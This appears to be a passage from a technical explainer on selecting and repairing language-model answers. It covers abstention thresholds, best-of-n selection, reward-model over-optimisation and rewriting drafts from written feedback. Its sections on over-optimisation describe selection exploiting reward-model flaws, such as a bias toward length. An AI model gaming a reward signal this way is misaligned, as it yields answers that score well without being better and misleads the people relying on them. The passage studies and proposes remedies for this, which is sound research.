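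Among the short questions the system attempted, the threshold roughly halved the error rate, from 20% to 10%. But it also removed more good answers than bad ones. Out of 100 short questions, the system would originally have given 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. With the threshold, it gives about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, and declines 30 questions. It would have answered about 17 of those 30 well and 13 badly.

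Declining to answer is worthwhile if a bad answer does more than 17/13, or about 1.3, times as much harm as a good answer does good. This is clearly true for a question about drug doses, but less clearly for one about a pop song. The threshold did better on the ELI5 questions, where, by the same arithmetic, about 11 of the 30 declined answers would have been good and about 19 bad.

It is a little surprising that one threshold worked for all questions, because the Bradley–Terry loss only compares answers to the same question. In principle, the scores for one question could all be five points higher than those for another. GopherCite's reward model also learned to predict whether an individual answer was plausible and supported, which may have kept its scores comparable across questions. Menick and colleagues note that the system beat the reference answers' 83.5% when it could decline to answer.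 But the 83.5% covers every question, and nobody tested how well people would do if they could skip the hard ones.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Generating more drafts can make the selected answer worse when a reward model does the selecting, because a larger set is more likely to include a draft that the model overrates. This would not happen with a perfect selector. Researchers call the result over-optimisation, in which the selected draft's score keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls.

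Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on 90% of these labels and used the proxies to select drafts. They could then score the selected drafts with the gold model. The drafts came from a version of GPT-3 that had been trained to imitate human-written answers but not trained on comparisons.

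At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Later it peaked and fell. For best-of-*n*, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

Here α is the rate of improvement at the start and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. The researchers chose this formula based on results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, reached higher peaks. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. In one test, training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

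The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where KL is four times as large. If quality peaked at *n* = 32, the gain would not disappear entirely until around *n* = 60,000. Best-of-*n* over-optimises slowly because KL grows with the logarithm of *n*, so over-optimisation is probably not a serious concern for a developer who picks from 4 or 16 drafts with a decent reward model. The risk is greater with a weak reward model, because the curve peaks earlier, and with reinforcement learning, which can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* can at any practical *n*.

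Gao and colleagues discuss two main reasons why the proxy and gold scores part ways. One is plain noise. If the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error, then some drafts win because their errors were favourable. When both parts follow normal distributions, the expected quality of a draft is

quality above average = (score above average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

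If the noise in the scores has the same variance as the drafts' true quality, a draft that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall in quality.

The fall probably comes from drafts unlike those in the training data. Among ordinary drafts, longer ones may be more informative, so the reward model learns to favour length. Harder selection then picks extremely long drafts, whose extra length no longer makes them more informative. GopherCite's human ratings hint at this. After reinforcement learning, raters judged a smaller share of its answers to ELI5 questions plausible as the number of drafts grew.

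The gold model is still only a model, and its scores measure general quality, so factual accuracy could peak earlier or later. The experiment also leaves out the errors people make when labeling comparisons, such as preferring a confident but wrong answer.

### How much selection the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all answers is relevant to any given question. People have made *M* comparisons. Whatever method a developer uses to select an answer, the expected gain over a random one is at most

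σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where *K* is the KL divergence from the original model.

This formula has two limits. The limit from *K* holds because a procedure that stays close to the original distribution can't concentrate on the rare excellent answers. For best-of-4, it allows a gain of up to 1.13σ, and a perfect selector achieves 1.03σ when quality is normally distributed. The limit from *M* holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant. The developer knows nothing about the others, and so can do no better than find the best of those 2*pM*.

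Aouad and colleagues conclude that *K* should grow in step with ln(pM). Selecting less than this makes too little use of the human feedback, and selecting more risks over-optimisation. Since *K* is roughly ln n − 1 for large *n*, the useful number of drafts grows at most in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The gain grows very slowly. Ignoring *p*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise its ceiling by only about 40%.

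They tested the rule in an updated version of the gold-model experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 questions, and they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each of 128 new questions, the proxies then selected from up to 8,192 drafts written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions.

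For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold score at any *n*. With the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for *M* itself. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and tests showed no clear difference between it and √(ln M). For the larger proxies, the tests supported √(ln M) over ln M. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fit was slightly looser but the pattern was the same.

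Under either logarithmic curve, each doubling of the comparisons helps less than the one before. But the theory's ceiling is probably too strict for real reward models. The theory treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of every other, whereas a reward model trained on many comparisons in which answers with invented dates lost can give a lower score to a new answer with an invented date. In the theory, only *p* represents this ability to generalise. The experiment also used only a machine's preferences, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to later work.

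### Repairs

The simplest fix is to stop at a sensible *n*, but this is hard to find because real developers have no gold model. Nakano and colleagues trained a second, validation reward model on a separate set of comparisons and used it to score the drafts that the first one had chosen. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to *n* = 64. They expected its scores to be too high at much larger *n*, since two reward models with similar training will share some weaknesses.

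Developers can also use several reward models for the selection itself. Suppose three of them score one draft 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 0.6, 3.5 and 4.0. The second draft has the higher average, 2.7 against 2.0, but it also has the lowest single score, which suggests that at least one model has detected a fault or is scoring text unlike its training data. A cautious rule ranks drafts by their lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, and picks the first draft. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such rules in the gold-model setup and found that they reduced over-optimisation, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. These rules can't help when all the reward models make the same mistake, which may happen if the annotators never noticed a certain kind of error.

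Soft best-of-*n* picks a draft at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(b × score), instead of always returning the top one. With *b* = 1, drafts scoring 2, 1 and 0 have a 67%, 24% and 9% chance. Setting *b* to zero gives every draft an equal chance, and a very large *b* gives ordinary best-of-*n*. Aouad and colleagues also ran their experiment with this weighting, and the peak gains followed the same √(ln M) curve. Softer selection gives a developer finer control over how strongly selection favors high scores, but it doesn't add to what the reward model learned from people.

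To correct the reward model, the developer needs new comparisons, preferably of the drafts that selection now returns. These drafts are the most likely to exploit a flaw in the reward model, and an annotator who rejects one supplies evidence of that flaw. Nakano and colleagues suspect that best-of-*n* outperformed reinforcement learning in WebGPT partly because many of their comparisons already involved answers that a reward model had selected. Gao and colleagues calculate that, for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total change into *k* rounds with a new reward model each time should raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to ln *k*. They assume that each reward model is as good as the last, and they did not test the prediction.

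## Rewriting a draft from written criticism

When every draft contains the same error, people often correct it by writing what is wrong with one draft and having a language model produce the corrected version. They don't have to find new wording themselves or rely on the model to find the error.

### What goes in and what comes out

The rewriting model receives the question or source document *x*, the draft *y* and the written feedback *f*. It then writes a new answer *y′* in the usual way, one token at a time, according to the probabilities

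P(y′ | x, y, f)

A rewrite without feedback, the baseline for what the person's words contribute, leaves out *f*.

Liu and colleagues join the pieces into one text and label each as article, candidate, instruction or explanation. For the iguana story, the input contains the BBC report, the summary by Pegasus and the annotator's two comments. The annotator wrote the instruction, "Remove the information about Planet Earth II from the summary", by filling in a template. There are six templates, five for removing, adding, replacing, modifying and rewriting information and one for anything else. The model should produce the annotator's edit, which is the summary sentence without the name "Planet Earth II".

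Feedback works by changing the probabilities of the next token. Suppose the model has written as far as "the iguana v snakes scene". With only the article and the draft as input, it might give "in" a probability of 0.7, because the draft continues that way, and "was" a probability of 0.25. With the feedback added, "was" might rise to 0.96 and "in" fall to 0.02. Most of the sentence should stay as it is. The model's tendency to copy its input helps with that, but it can also carry the error into the rewrite.

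Liu and colleagues measured how much each piece of feedback helped. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on human edits and scored how much the words in its rewrites overlapped with the annotator's version, where 100 is a perfect match. The original drafts scored 76.0. Rewrites without feedback scored 77.0, rewrites with the explanation 81.8, rewrites with the instruction 88.7, and rewrites with both 89.2. These scores measure how closely the model followed the annotator more than how accurate its rewrites were, since an annotator's edit is only one of several good corrections.

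A developer can get several rewrites by sampling from the model repeatedly with the same input. Scheurer and colleagues did this with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. In the example above, "was" passes 0.95 on its own, so no rewrite could continue with "in". Where the model is less certain, the draws differ. One rewrite of the iguana summary might drop the name, and another might replace it with "a Sir David Attenborough-fronted programme". A third might drop the name but wrongly add that the snakes chased several iguanas. The developer still needs a way to choose among them.

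### Removing a named word

Before they tried summaries, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether language models could follow written feedback. They generated sentences containing one to ten insults and the phrase "nice person", then asked a model to remove up to three named insults and change nothing else. In one example, the model had to take "jerk" out of "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot."

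The smallest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 1.2% of the time. The rate was 1.7% with about 1 billion parameters, 8.2% with 6.7 billion and 38.5% with 175 billion. Versions that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions did no better, and the largest scored 35.8%.

The scoring was strict. The correct answer in the example was "such a nice person and an idiot", without a comma, so a model that removed the insult but kept the comma before "and" would have failed. The largest model may therefore have followed the feedback more often than 38.5% suggests. Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the largest models were worth using and ran all their later experiments with them. That was reasonable for models of that period, but much smaller models could follow feedback soon afterwards.

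### What a second attempt achieves by itself

The summary experiment used annotators' written comments on draft summaries of Reddit posts. A model that OpenAI had already trained on human judgements wrote both the drafts and the rewrites. It used the feedback to rewrite each draft five times, and a model judge picked the rewrite that seemed to follow the feedback best. Human evaluators then ranked the results for 500 posts.

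| Version | Preferred to the first draft | Addressed the main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Rewrite with feedback, random pick | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewrite with feedback, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Summary written by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

If rewriting made no difference, evaluators would prefer the rewrite half the time. Rewriting without feedback raised that rate by 9.4 percentage points, feedback added another 4.5, and selection another 5.2. So about half of the total gain came from asking the model to improve its own draft without feedback.

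The drafts averaged 29 tokens, while the limit was 48 and the annotators' own summaries averaged 41. In the training data, 77% of the written comments were about missing content. A model that simply added another detail would therefore often have improved the summary, and would sometimes have added the detail the annotator wanted.

A second attempt doesn't always help, though. In Scheurer and colleagues' 2022 experiment, evaluators preferred rewrites made without feedback to the first drafts 50.3% of the time, which is effectively no gain. That experiment gave the model different instructions, and the researchers judged the summaries themselves.

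The feedback clearly changed the content of the rewrites, because the share that addressed the main criticism rose by almost 19 points. The evidence that it made people like the rewrites more is weaker, since each preference figure has a standard error of about two points and chance could account for a good part of the 4.5-point gain. Later models also resolved more problems when given feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the problems in its answers without feedback and 89% with it, while a small one went from 26% to 53%.

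The evaluators judged overall quality, so none of the figures in the table measures factual accuracy. Only 16% of the training comments were about accuracy. The 57.4% figure combines all kinds of criticism, so the rate for factual errors could be quite different.

Writing the criticism also took almost as long as writing the whole summary. Annotators spent an average of 183 seconds writing a comment, 196 seconds writing an ideal summary and 62 seconds making a comparison. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the draft 83.2% of the time and the summaries rewritten from comments 69.1% of the time, so annotators could get a better result with 13 more seconds of writing. For a text this short, written criticism saves hardly any effort if the aim is just to fix one answer. It should save much more on a long report with one bad paragraph, where the critic writes a sentence and the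 model does the rewriting.

### Detecting, criticising and rewriting

The annotators in these experiments had to find a fault before they could describe it. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, gave that job to a separate model and split the correction of a summary into three steps:

1. **Detect.** A program splits the summary into sentences. MiniCheck, a small model that checks claims against a document, labels each sentence as supported or unsupported. If it flags none, the summary stays unchanged.
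2. **Criticise.** For each flagged sentence, a language model names the unsupported words, explains the problem and suggests a correction.
3. **Rewrite.** A language model receives the document, the summary and all the criticisms together, with an instruction to change as little as possible.

In the iguana example, the annotator did the first two steps, but here models did all three. The results therefore show how well the division of labour works, but not what human feedback adds. The criticisms came from GPT-4 or from smaller Llama models that Wadhwa and colleagues had fine-tuned on GPT-4's criticisms. Their developers had already trained all these models on human judgements.

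The split helps small models because finding an error and describing it are different skills. A Llama model trained to do both in one step learned to answer "no error" almost every time and identified only 1% of the errors that human annotators had described. When MiniCheck flagged the sentences first, a Llama model trained to criticise them identified 58%. GPT-4 did better without the split. It identified 76% of the errors when it checked every sentence itself and 61% when it saw only the sentences that MiniCheck had flagged.

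Wadhwa and colleagues tested the method on 267 short summaries of broadcast interviews and 272 longer summaries of other texts. The longer summaries averaged over 200 words. GPT-4 rated each summary's factual consistency from 1 to 5 before and after correction. The Llama 3 models in the results below have 8 billion parameters and additional training for the task.

| Steps | GPT-4, short summaries | Llama 3, short summaries | GPT-4, long summaries | Llama 3, long summaries |
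|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite only | 4.47 → 4.69 | 4.47 → 4.67 | 4.51 → 4.59 | 4.51 → 4.59 |
| Criticise, rewrite | 4.46 → 4.95 | 4.45 → 4.49 | 4.51 → 4.79 | 4.50 → 4.52 |
| Detect, rewrite | 4.48 → 4.94 | 4.47 → 4.66 | 4.54 → 4.81 | 4.46 → 4.53 |
| Detect, criticise, rewrite | 4.44 → 4.97 | 4.45 → 4.79 | 4.53 → 4.74 | 4.50 → 4.54 |

Adding either detection or criticism at least doubled GPT-4's gain from plain rewriting, and adding both made little further difference. On short summaries, Llama 3 gained most when it had all three steps. On long summaries, it gained almost nothing from any method by this measure. The ratings started close to the maximum of 5, which left little room for improvement, and GPT-4 sometimes rated its own rewrites.

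The three-step method has a larger advantage on a second measure. With this method, the share of long summaries that MiniCheck classified as fully supported rose by 23 percentage points for GPT-4 and 24 for Llama 3. With detection and rewriting but no criticism, it rose by only 6 and 4 points. But MiniCheck was also used to choose which sentences to correct, so a change that MiniCheck classifies as supported counts as an improvement even when MiniCheck is wrong.

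MiniCheck's flags on the interview summaries were correct 54% of the time, and it caught 64% of the unsupported sentences. The reported figures imply that about 24 in every 100 sentences were unsupported. MiniCheck would flag about 15 of those and miss 9, and it would also flag about 13 sentences that were fine. The instruction for the second step is written as if every flagged sentence contains an error, so the critic has to explain nonexistent faults in those 13. A careful human critic should do better, because a person can read a flagged sentence and decide to leave it alone.

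More detailed criticism also led to higher-rated rewrites. The researchers trained one Llama 3 critic to point out only the unsupported words, and another to also give a reason and suggest a correction. With the same rewriting model, the more detailed criticism raised GPT-4's rating of short summaries by 0.39, compared with 0.19 for the simpler criticism, and its rating of long summaries by 0.19, compared with 0.04. This suggests that annotators who mark a faulty passage should also write a brief reason and correction, although the critics in this test were models.

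The researchers also read 50 rewrites from each model to see whether it had followed the criticism. On average, GPT-4 acted on 92% of the points, the fine-tuned Llama 3 model on 96% and the older Llama 2 model on 69%. So by 2024 an 8-billion-parameter model could reliably follow specific feedback, while GPT-3 models of a similar size had almost never done so on the simpler task of removing a word.

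Some of the improvement in consistency came from cutting text. Among the long summaries that changed, the average length fell from about 235 words to about 200 with both GPT-4 and Llama 3. These cuts can remove useful information, such as the name of the BBC series.

### When good feedback doesn't fix the answer

A model that can delete an unsupported phrase on request may still fail when it has to work out the correction. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this under near-ideal conditions in *Feedback Friction*. One model tried to answer a question. If the answer was wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake using the correct answer and, for some tests, a full worked solution. The first model then tried again, with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, for up to ten attempts in total.

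The feedback could describe the faulty step and how to proceed, but a program searched it for the correct answer and masked any match. The model retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could not fall from one attempt to the next.

Even so, every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the best models finished 15 to 25 points short of that score, or about five to seven problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they finished 3 to 8 points short. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning before it answers, and several Llama models.

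Better feedback helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME when it received GPT-4.1 mini's explanations of what it had done wrong, compared with 46.7% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%.

The models often repeated answers that the feedback had already rejected. On multiple-choice questions, they kept choosing the same one or two options, even though eliminating each rejected option on a four-option question guarantees a correct answer within four attempts.

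To find out whether poor feedback was the cause, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that the two Claude versions never solved. It labeled 63% to 100% of them, depending on the test, as failures to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest as cases of poor feedback. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed with 96% of the labels.

The researchers then looked for a cause. Models that assigned high probability to their first answers were no harder to correct. Neither the familiarity of a topic, estimated from Wikipedia page views, nor the number of reasoning steps a problem needed made a difference. The questions themselves weren't the cause either, because different models kept failing on different ones. These checks make the obvious explanations unlikely, but Jiang and colleagues don't have another.

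Raising the temperature with each attempt made the answers more varied but seldom more correct. A better remedy was to sample 25 answers each time, discard any that the model had already tried, and pick one of the rest at random. Scores improved on every kind of test but still fell short of the attainable level.

No person wrote any of this feedback, and human feedback could be either worse or better. A human critic usually doesn't have a worked solution, so human feedback on a hard problem will often be worse. But a human critic can also supply the correction, whereas the program masked the answer in GPT-4.1 mini's comments. A comment such as "Remove the information about *Planet Earth II*" leaves the model almost nothing to work out. The criticisms that Wadhwa and colleagues tested included a suggested correction, which probably explains why models carried out over 90% of them. The plateau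 is therefore mainly a concern for feedback that explains a mistake and leaves the model to find the right answer.

### Newer models and unreliable critics

Later tests suggest that the problem extends beyond the models in *Feedback Friction*. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models made limited use of a teacher's feedback over several turns on difficult mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks. GPT-5 did consistently better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models all date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared, so the problem may now be smaller.

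More detailed feedback doesn't always help either. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved up to 68% of planning puzzles when given suggestions about what to do next, but with another prompting method, its results got steadily worse as the feedback became more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well when it could save its progress and try again as it did with detailed suggestions. Much of its gain therefore probably came from the extra attempts. Similarly, a second attempt without feedback accounted for half of the improvement in the Reddit summaries.

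Models may repeat mistakes partly because the rejected answer is still in their input. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested this with six small models that call software tools. After a call failed, the program added the call and its error message to the input. The log-probability of writing exactly the same call again then rose by 17.38 nats on average, which multiplies the probability by about 35 million. The starting probability was tiny, but when the models always chose the most likely token, they repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the input, whatever the error message said.

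A rewriting model also needs the faulty draft in its input so that it can keep the good parts. Copying from the draft may therefore contribute to the plateau that Jiang and colleagues found, although their models were much larger. Copying would also explain why discarding repeated answers helped.

The opposite failure is to give up a correct answer because a critic objects. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), models answered chemistry questions and were then told their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22% to 32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the critic would have to be right more than about 79% to 84% of the time for such messages to fix more answers than they spoiled.

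MiniCheck's flags, at 54%, would fall far short of that. But a bare "wrong" is the least useful kind of criticism, because it doesn't give the model a reason it can check against the source. The result also shows a risk that *Feedback Friction* leaves out by retrying only wrong answers. A person who comments on real drafts will sometimes object to a correct statement, and a model that obeys every comment will then introduce an error.

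Feedback is most useful when it contains information the model lacks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that a model's criticism of its own work can't identify information missing from its knowledge. A better-informed critic can point out what is missing. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test on problems where a model's earlier attempts had all failed. After written criticism from a larger model, 17% of the rewrites were correct.

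When the model wrote four rewrites per problem instead of one, the share of problems with at least one correct rewrite rose from 17% to 27.6%. If the rewrites had succeeded independently of one another, the share would have been about 53%, so rewrites, like drafts, tended to fail on the same problems. A user benefits from the extra rewrites only if someone can tell which one is correct.

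## Choosing among the rewrites

Recent models still fail to address much of the feedback they receive. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at each task, with feedback after every failure. The feedback came from tests, graders and other models rather than from people. Claude Opus 5.5 compared 842 revisions with the preceding feedback and labelled 44% as addressing all of it, 34% some of it and 22% none.

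In one task, the model had to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline off-topic questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. After feedback that it should have declined, GPT-5.2 still answered in every later attempt and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. A smaller model, Qwen3 Coder Flash, returned exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions.

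Other revisions addressed every point but still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous version had met. This was less common in coding than in tasks with many separate requirements. A selector therefore has to check both whether a rewrite fixed the fault and whether it added a new one. Suppose half of all rewrites fix the fault and one in five adds an error, independently of each other. A random pick then fixes the fault without adding an error 40% of the time. If at least one rewrite contains the fix, a selector that recognises every fix but ignores new errors picks a good rewrite 80% of the time.

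### Similarity to the feedback

In their 2022 study, Scheurer and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the list for the written feedback, *f*, with the list for each rewrite, *y′*, using cosine similarity:

similarity = (f · y′) / (|f| × |y′|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The program kept the rewrite with the highest value, on the assumption that feedback often describes what the better text would contain.

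Choosing the rewrite that most resembles the comment works for a comment such as "Mention that she wants advice about her landlord", because a summary that follows it will contain many of the same words. A comment such as "This misses the point of the post" gives the program almost nothing to match. For "Remove the information about *Planet Earth II*", the method probably favours the wrong rewrite, since a summary that still names the series resembles the comment more closely than one that doesn't.

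Most of the 2022 feedback was probably of the first kind, because the researchers wrote it themselves. Evaluators preferred a randomly picked rewrite to the first draft 60.5% of the time, and the most similar rewrite 67.0% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so even this success was modest.

Scheurer and colleagues blame the method's failure in 2023 on the more varied comments of their 31 annotators. That is plausible, but they also cut the number of rewrites from 20 to five and brought in independent evaluators, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the failure.

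### Asking a model for "Yes" or "No"

ILF replaced similarity with a model judge. The judge receives the post, the first summary, the feedback and one rewrite, followed by a question such as "Does the new summary incorporate the feedback provided? Answer Yes or No." The program doesn't wait for the answer. It looks up the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words and computes

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

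If "Yes" has a probability of 0.42 and "No" 0.28, the score is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.60. The remaining 0.30 belongs to other words the judge might have started its reply with, and the division removes their influence. A rewrite with 0.45 for both "Yes" and "No" would score 0.50, despite its higher probability of "Yes". Using probabilities also lets the program rank five rewrites that would all have received a "Yes".

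Small changes in the wording of the question can change the score. Scheurer and colleagues therefore had a co-author who was new to the project write five versions, two of which ask for "True" or "False" instead, and averaged the five scores. With invented numbers for two rewrites of the iguana summary, the calculation looks like this:

| Version of the question | Rewrite without the name | Rewrite with the name |
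|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The first and fifth versions would have picked the wrong rewrite, but the average picks the right one. However, the questions cover only whether a rewrite follows the feedback. A rewrite that drops the name and adds that the snakes chased several iguanas still follows the feedback, so it deserves a "Yes" and could well be chosen.

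### The longest rewrite wins

To compare selectors, Scheurer and colleagues had people rank rewrites of summaries from a development set of 200 posts. They then measured how often each selector's choice ranked above a randomly picked rewrite, counting a tie as half a win. The same model generated the rewrites and served as the judge, and OpenAI had already trained it on human judgements.

| Selector | Win rate against a random pick |
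|---|---|
| Similarity to the feedback | 48.3% |
| Model judge, single question | 50.0% to 58.0% |
| Model judge, average of five questions | 56.0% |
| Reward model based on GPT-3 | 61.8% |
| Reward model based on OPT | 63.3% |
| Longest rewrite | 65.0% |

Each figure has a standard error of about three points. If the random pick could be the same rewrite the selector chose, even a perfect selector would reach only about 90%. The judge's 56.0% is two standard errors above chance, so it probably does slightly better than guessing. The five questions scored 55.1% on average when used singly, so averaging them added little accuracy. Averaging mainly protects a developer from unknowingly choosing the question that scored 50.0%.

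Choosing the longest rewrite had the highest win rate, though it requires no understanding of the post or the feedback. This is partly because the 48-token limit kept even the longest rewrites short, and most of the feedback asked for missing content. The evaluators were also told to give coverage more weight than brevity, so an extra detail would usually help.

The result counts against the judge, since a selector that recognised good rewrites should beat one that simply picks the longest. It also casts doubt on the human ranking as a standard for comparing selectors, because the evaluators ranked overall quality while the judge answered a narrower question about the feedback. On that question the judge did better than chance, since its choices addressed the main criticism about eight percentage points more often than random picks did. The same figure is not available for the longest rewrites,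 so we cannot tell which selector was better at finding corrections.

Even so, more than 40% of the judge's choices failed to address the main criticism. If the five rewrites had succeeded independently, at least one would have addressed it for 97% of posts. The actual share is lower because rewrites tend to fail together, but the judge probably passed over many good rewrites.

Choosing longer summaries could increase factual errors. If each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a summary with three claims has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with five claims has a 23% chance. An evaluator who values detail and doesn't check every claim would still rank the longer one higher. Scheurer and colleagues treated length as a trick specific to this task and used the five-question judge in the rest of their work, which seems right.

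### Reward models trained on comparisons

Scheurer and colleagues trained the two reward models in the table on the annotators' 5,000 comparisons of first drafts. They trained the models to answer "Yes" for the preferred summary in each pair and "No" for the other when asked whether the summary was excellent. The scoring formula was the same as before, but training on people's choices had changed the probabilities it used.

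Neither reward model was given the written feedback, yet both had higher win rates than the judge that was. This is more evidence that the evaluators rewarded general quality rather than the correction of a particular fault. The reward models may also have learned to favour longer answers.

A reward model needs a fair amount of suitable data. The 13-billion-parameter OPT model predicted annotators' choices 53.4% of the time after training on 100 comparisons, 67.2% after 1,000 and 73.4% after 5,000. The source of the comparisons also seems to matter. A smaller model trained on the same 5,000 comparisons scored 69.6%, while Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, which was the same size but trained on about 64,000 of their own comparisons, scored 63.8%. These two models had different training objectives, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

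### Running the rewrite

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to short Python programs, where they could use unit tests to select rewrites. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. In one example, a function should add up every other number in a list, starting with the first, but the draft adds up all of them. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the draft returns 10 instead of 4 and fails the test. The annotator explained the mistake and suggested taking every other number before adding. A rewrite that does this returns 4 and passes.

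The researchers used tasks that CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model with no earlier training on human feedback, had failed in all 30 attempts. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 44 human corrections, then had the copy write 30 rewrites from human feedback for each of 128 other tasks. On average, 19% of the rewrites passed their tests, and 61% of the tasks had at least one rewrite that passed.

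A rewrite picked at random would have passed 19% of the time. Using the tests to choose raised this to 61%, the highest rate possible, because the other 39% of tasks had no passing rewrite. The model judge's gain on the Reddit summaries was about eight points, but it had only five rewrites to choose from, and summarization is a different kind of task.

Tests are much more reliable because they check whether the program returns the right results, which is what the user wants. Length and confident wording don't affect the outcome. But each task had only three tests, so a program could pass all of them and still fail on an empty list.

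Chen and colleagues also point out that passing the tests doesn't prove a rewrite followed the feedback, since the model may have found a different solution. To check this, they gave the original CodeGen-Mono model feedback written for a different task. The chance that at least one of ten rewrites passed was 4.0%, compared with 13.8% with the right feedback. So relevant feedback helped, but the model sometimes produced a passing rewrite without it.

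Open factual questions have no equivalent of a unit test. A programmer can specify that the input 1, 2, 3, 4 should return 4 without knowing how to write the function. For a question about when a wrecked ship was raised, the expected output is the answer itself, so writing the test requires already knowing the answer. A summary can be checked against its source, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim requires understanding both. Chen and colleagues used a model judge for summaries because no automatic check of them is completely precise.

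Programs can still do part of this work. A simple search can confirm that "*Planet Earth II*" no longer appears in a rewrite. But it would also pass a rewrite that says "*Blue Planet II*", and it wouldn't detect the extra iguanas. GopherCite had the same limitation, because its program guaranteed that every quotation was exact but not that the answer was true.

### Judges that check a single correction

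Newer work asks judges to do more than answer "Yes". *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* gives its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the question, the faulty answer, the feedback and a rewrite. The judge must summarise what the feedback asks for, compare the two versions and look for anything that got worse before deciding whether the rewrite fixed the problem. In principle, this covers both of a selector's tasks.

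The researchers tested the judge on errors they had planted in good answers, such as a wrong software library or a reversed condition. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.81 on 94 rewrites. On 63 rewrites that responded to complaints from real users, kappa was only 0.24.

The difference probably comes from what the judge was told. For the planted errors, the feedback explained how to fix the problem, so the judge could look for that change. If a real user writes only that something is wrong, the judge can see that the model changed the answer, but not whether the new version is right. For this reason, the researchers treat its verdicts on real conversations as approximate. Asking the judge about one named problem still seems better than asking it to choose between two answers, because judges often choose the uncorrected one.

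The same approach works for checking people's revisions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), a study of conference paper reviews, used a model to decide whether reviewers had incorporated each suggestion they received. Checking one suggestion at a time also shows which points a revision missed, which a single "Yes" or "No" for a long list of comments can't do.

### Asking a person

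People are slow at choosing among rewrites. Finding the best of five Reddit summaries takes four comparisons, or about four minutes, and the annotators could write an ideal summary themselves in less time. For long answers, the comparison may not be feasible. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* reports that a small human comparison of rewrites was too hard because the answers were long and covered too many specialist subjects. Even when checking a single correction, the annotators couldn't guarantee that the rewrite had introduced no new mistakes.

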